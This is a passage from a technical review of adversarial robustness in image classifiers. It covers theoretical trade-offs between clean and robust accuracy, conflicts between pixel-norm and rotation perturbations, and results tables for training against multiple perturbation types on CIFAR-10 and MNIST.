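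A perturbation that can change every feature by up to 0.06 can move the average from 0.03 to −0.03, and a classifier that relies on the average is then wrong 99.9% of the time. The same perturbation cannot change the first feature from +1 to −1, so a classifier that uses only that feature is right 95% of the time with or without the perturbation.

No classifier can combine the advantages of both. If the first feature is right with probability $p$, Tsipras and colleagues prove that

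$$\text{clean accuracy} \ge 1-\delta \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With $p = 0.95$, the limit is $19\delta$, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%.

The factor of 19 comes from inputs whose first feature and weak features point to different labels. In clean data, 5% of inputs have a misleading first feature, and the classifier should rely on the weak features. After the perturbation, 95% of inputs have misleading weak features, and the classifier should rely on the first feature. The two groups look identical, so the classifier has to treat them the same way, and the second group is 19 times as large.

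More data cannot help, because the theorem holds even for a classifier that knows the exact distribution. In the linear model, by contrast, the harm came from having too little data. The results of Raghunathan and colleagues suggest that this also explains at least part of the loss on CIFAR-10.

### Why rotations need not force one

Yang and colleagues reply that rotations and shifts, unlike pixel noise, form groups, which means that one can undo any rotation or combine two into a third. In the idealised case, this sorts all pictures into separate sets, each containing the versions of one picture. If the label depends only on the set, a classifier can give the same answer for every picture in a set without losing accuracy.

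They prove that the classifier with the lowest worst-case loss then also has the lowest clean loss, provided that data are unlimited and the network can represent every invariant function. If the clean data also include every version in each set, then under a mild condition on the loss the best clean classifier must be invariant.

Limits on pixel changes don't sort pictures in this way, because a picture can be within the limit of two others that have different labels, as happens with the weak features above. The proof therefore doesn't apply to the data that Tsipras and colleagues describe, and the two theorems are compatible.

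The SVHN results fit the theory. House numbers appear at various angles, a small tilt never changes the digit, and clean accuracy rose. But on CIFAR-10, the method with the best worst-case accuracy in the table lowered clean accuracy by 1.7 points. The theorem doesn't rule this out for finite data, and Lawrence and colleagues saw a much larger loss with rotated three-dimensional shapes. In practice, rotating a picture also cuts off its corners, and two 30-degree turns make a 60-degree turn, which is outside the tested range.

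### Perturbations that exclude each other

Researchers measure the size of a pixel perturbation in different ways. The $\ell_\infty$ size is the largest absolute change to any pixel, the $\ell_1$ size is the sum of the absolute changes, and the $\ell_2$ size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If three pixels change by 0.3, 0.4 and 0, these sizes are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.5, respectively. An $\ell_\infty$ limit allows a small change to every pixel, while an $\ell_1$ limit allows large changes to a few.

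Tramèr and Boneh prove that these demands can conflict, using almost the same example as Tsipras and colleagues. An $\ell_\infty$ perturbation of 0.06 reverses all the weak features but not the first. An $\ell_1$ perturbation of 2 can turn the first feature from +1 to −1 but can hardly affect the weak ones, because moving their average from 0.03 to 0 takes a total change of 300.

An input whose first feature points to +1 and whose weak features point to −1 could be a +1 example after the $\ell_\infty$ perturbation or a −1 example after the $\ell_1$ perturbation, and nothing in the input shows which. A classifier's accuracies under these two perturbations always add up to 100%, so on average it does no better than guessing. In the linear model, one set of weights could meet the requirements of both copies, but here no classifier can be accurate under both perturbations, even with more training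 data or a larger network.

A similar argument applies to rotations and shifts. If these can move the reliable feature to many positions, a classifier can remain robust to them by ignoring those positions and using the weak features instead. But it is then vulnerable to small changes in every pixel.

### Rotations against pixel changes

In *You can't have it all*, Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2020) studied this conflict with random rotations and shifts. They trained ordinary convolutional networks, and networks designed to handle rotation, on four image datasets. In one series, they widened the range of random rotations in training from 0 to 180 degrees in either direction. In the other, they trained adversarially with increasing $\ell_\infty$ limits, up to 8/255 on photographs. They then measured how often a prediction stayed the same after a random rotation or an adversarial pixel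 change.

Training on wider rotations made predictions progressively more stable under rotation but less stable under pixel changes, and stronger adversarial training had the opposite effect. One CIFAR-10 network trained on the full range of rotations changed more than half of its predictions under pixel changes of just 2/255. Results were similar with shifts instead of rotations, and with TRADES as the adversarial training method.

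Stable predictions can be wrong, since a network that always predicts the same class is perfectly stable. Kamath and colleagues do show the same trend in accuracy for some CIFAR-10 networks. However, the networks in the first series were not adversarially trained and had little resistance to pixel changes that they could lose.

They also trained networks on random shifts and then adversarially, and the second stage removed the gains from the first. Forgetting may partly explain this, because the stages came one after the other. Tramèr and Boneh trained on both at once and got a better result. Their CIFAR-10 network classified 65.7% of pictures correctly under both the worst pixel change and the worst small rotation and shift, tested separately, compared with 8.7% after training on pixel changes alone and 0% after training on rotations and shifts alone.

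In Kamath and colleagues' theoretical example, the weak features form a ring. One label gives them a fixed pattern of pluses and minuses, and the other label gives the reverse. A rotation moves the pattern around the ring but leaves the first feature in place. The best classifier for unrotated inputs is right at least 97% of the time on those inputs, but at most 85% of the time after a rotation.

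Their theorem applies to a classifier that is right with probability at least $1-\eta$ under every allowed pixel change. As $\eta$ approaches 0 and $p$ approaches one half, its accuracy approaches 75% under random quarter-turns and 50% under random half-turns. But no classifier can meet those conditions, because the allowed changes include leaving the input unchanged. Combined with an inequality in the proof, this limits robust accuracy to $p$, or about 50%.

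With $p = 0.95$, a classifier that uses only the first feature is right 95% of the time on clean, rotated and perturbed inputs. The example therefore again shows a conflict between pixel robustness and the highest clean accuracy, but it doesn't establish a conflict between pixel robustness and rotation robustness. The evidence for the second conflict comes from the experiments and from Tramèr and Boneh's proof, in which a rotation can hide the reliable feature.

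### Averaging the losses or taking the worst

There are two simple ways to train against several kinds of perturbation. For sets $\Delta_1, \dots, \Delta_n$, one can average the worst losses or use only the largest:

$$\text{average: } \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\max_{\delta\in\Delta_k} L \qquad\qquad \text{worst: } \max_{k}\,\max_{\delta\in\Delta_k} L$$

Suppose one network has losses of 1 and 1 on two kinds of perturbation, and another has losses of 0.2 and 1.4. The second network has the lower average loss (0.8 versus 1), but the first has the lower worst-case loss (1 versus 1.4).

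The corresponding measure is union accuracy, the share of pictures that the network classifies correctly under every kind of perturbation. It can be far below the accuracy for each kind alone. For example, a network that scores 71% against one kind and 66% against another could have a union accuracy anywhere from 37% to 66%. Tramèr and Boneh tried both strategies on CIFAR-10, with perturbation limits of 4/255 for $\ell_\infty$ and 2000/255 for $\ell_1$.

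| Trained on (accuracy, %) | Clean | $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_1$ | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures | 95.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| $\ell_\infty$ only | 92.0 | 71.0 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| $\ell_1$ only | 90.8 | 53.4 | 66.2 | 53.1 |
| Both, average | 91.1 | 64.1 | 60.8 | 59.4 |
| Both, worst | 91.2 | 65.7 | 62.5 | 61.1 |

Training on $\ell_1$ perturbations gave considerable protection against $\ell_\infty$ ones, but training on $\ell_\infty$ gave little against $\ell_1$. Both mixtures had higher union accuracy than either specialised network. Their clean accuracy fell between that of the two specialised networks, so adding a second kind of perturbation reduced robustness somewhat but did not reduce clean accuracy further. If one network could match both specialised networks, union accuracy could reach 66.2%, about five points above the better mixture.

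Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, argue that both strategies suffer from searching each set separately. They instead run one search over the union of the sets:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i\ \max_{\delta\,\in\,\Delta_1\cup\dots\cup\Delta_n} L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big)$$

At each step, their search follows whichever kind of perturbation increases the loss most. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with limits of 0.03 for $\ell_\infty$, 0.5 for $\ell_2$ and 12 for $\ell_1$.

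| Trained on (accuracy, %) | Clean | $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_2$ | $\ell_1$ | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ only | 83.3 | 50.7 | 57.3 | 16.0 | 15.6 |
| $\ell_2$ only | 90.2 | 28.3 | 61.6 | 46.6 | 27.5 |
| $\ell_1$ only | 73.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| All three, worst | 81.0 | 44.9 | 61.7 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| All three, average | 84.6 | 42.5 | 65.0 | 54.0 | 40.6 |
| All three, combined search | 81.1 | 48.0 | 64.3 | 53.0 | 47.0 |

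The combined search had the highest union accuracy, 6.4 points above averaging, but its clean accuracy was 3.5 points lower. The network with the best clean accuracy, trained on $\ell_2$ alone, had a union accuracy of only 27.5%.

The $\ell_1$ specialist shows that narrow testing can overstate robustness. It scored 69.1% when tested with the kind of search used in its training, but 7.9% on a wider set of $\ell_1$ tests.

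### When mixing is a compromise

Training on several kinds of perturbation must compromise when the same input calls for different answers under different perturbations, as in Tramèr and Boneh's example. Lower scores on real images don't prove that such a conflict exists. Training on the worst loss should, in principle, directly target union accuracy. On CIFAR-10 it did worse than averaging the losses, but on MNIST it did better, where Maini and colleagues report 42.1% against 34.9%, and 58.4% for the combined search. These reversals suggest that the training procedure also contributed to the lower scores.

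Tramèr and Boneh identified one such fault on MNIST. Their networks learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold, so the training search had no slope to follow and missed perturbations that other tests found. Their better mixture had a union accuracy of 52.4%, but could have reached 71.8% if there were no conflict. The combined search reached 65.2% under similar tests, so about two thirds of the shortfall was avoidable. On CIFAR-10, under Tramèr and Boneh's limits, the combined search recovered about two of the five missing percentage points.

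Both of the mixed networks that Tramèr and Boneh trained on CIFAR-10 reached 100% accuracy on the training set, so lack of capacity doesn't explain the rest of the gap there. The networks' robustness didn't carry over to new pictures, perhaps because they memorised examples instead of finding features that withstand both kinds of perturbation.

Training against one kind of perturbation can also improve robustness to another. Maini and colleagues found that the combined search and averaging both did better on $\ell_2$ perturbations than the network trained on $\ell_2$ alone. When they left $\ell_2$ out of the combined search on MNIST, accuracy on $\ell_2$ perturbations fell by only 2% in a test with a single kind of search. Accuracy on the other two kinds fell by 1%, so including $\ell_2$ had helped with those as well.

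Training against more kinds of perturbation did not always give more protection against ordinary corruptions. On CIFAR-10-C, the $\ell_2$ specialist scored 82.7%, compared with 76.8% for averaging, 74.2% for the combined search and 66.0% for ordinary training. However, that last score is low compared with Yin and colleagues' ordinary network, which averaged 77.3% on the same kinds of corruption. Only the $\ell_2$ specialist scored higher than their network.

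A network that is robust to each of two perturbations separately may not be robust to both at once. Tramèr and Boneh tested their networks on blends, such as half the allowed rotation with half the allowed pixel change. Blending pixel changes and rotations lowered accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST. Blending $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ perturbations lowered it only from 61.1% to 58.0%. A developer who expects such combinations has reason to train on blends rather than on a pool of single perturbations.

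### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent methods have raised union accuracy only slightly. *S2O* (2026) adds a penalty on correlations between a network's weights to a 2024 method by Jiang and Singh, which aligns the network's predictions under different perturbations. The tests use a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with two sets of perturbation limits. The smaller limits are 2/255 for $\ell_\infty$, 0.5 for $\ell_2$ and 12 for $\ell_1$. The larger set raises the $\ell_\infty$ limit to 8/255 and the $\ell_2$ limit to 1.5, and keeps the $\ell_1$ limit at 12.

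| Method (clean / union accuracy, %) | Smaller limits | Larger limits |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 baseline | 85.6 / 56.4 | 74.6 / 35.6 |
| Quick fine-tuning, 2022 | 87.2 / 55.4 | 83.5 / 25.5 |
| Aligned predictions, 2024 | 86.3 / 59.1 | 74.4 / 37.1 |
| Aligned predictions with the new penalty, 2026 | 87.1 / 59.9 | 74.9 / 37.5 |

The newest method beats Tramèr and Boneh's 2019 baseline by 3.5 points with the smaller limits and by 1.9 points with the larger ones. These figures are not comparable with the 47.0% from the combined search because the limits differ.

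Protecting against three kinds of perturbation still lowers accuracy a lot on this network. With the larger limits, the newest method scores 43.4% on $\ell_\infty$ and 74.9% on clean pictures. *S2O* reports 52.4% and 83.8% for a ResNet-18 trained against $\ell_\infty$ alone, also at 8/255. The training recipes differ in other ways, so the gap is only a rough estimate of the accuracy lost by protecting against all three.

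*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) points out that much natural variation in images doesn't fit within any limit on pixel changes. In *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) therefore used 21 kinds of perturbation, including adversarial versions of fog, snow, blur and JPEG compression. They started from a network already trained on $\ell_\infty$ perturbations and fine-tuned it on one kind at a time, measuring how each step changed its robustness to the others.

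Training on pixel-limited perturbations improved robustness to most of the other kinds, but training on most of those other kinds reduced robustness to pixel-limited perturbations. Overall, the changes in robustness added up to a small net loss, even when each kind's effect on robustness to itself was included. Because the training steps were sequential, forgetting may again explain some of the lost robustness.

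Mixing all 21 kinds of perturbation worked better. The method from Wang and colleagues picks one kind at each step, favouring those that have recently helped most across the whole set. On CIFAR-10, it raised clean accuracy from 82.9% to 85.3% and average robust accuracy from 33.5% to 51.8%. The starting network had already lost clean accuracy to adversarial training, so the gain in clean accuracy doesn't show an advantage over ordinary training.

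Picking the kinds of perturbation at random gave 51.4%, nearly the same as computing and averaging all 21 losses at every step (51.5%), and took about a twentieth of the time. These figures are weighted averages, and union accuracy could be much lower.

The training mixture included all 21 kinds of perturbation, so the final scores don't measure robustness to unforeseen ones. The starting network had not been trained on the 18 kinds without a simple pixel limit, and it scored 35.9% on them, compared with 50.7% after training on them. But Wang and colleagues had adjusted the perturbation strengths so that the starting network would score between 20% and 60% on most of them, and the 35.9% largely reflects that choice.
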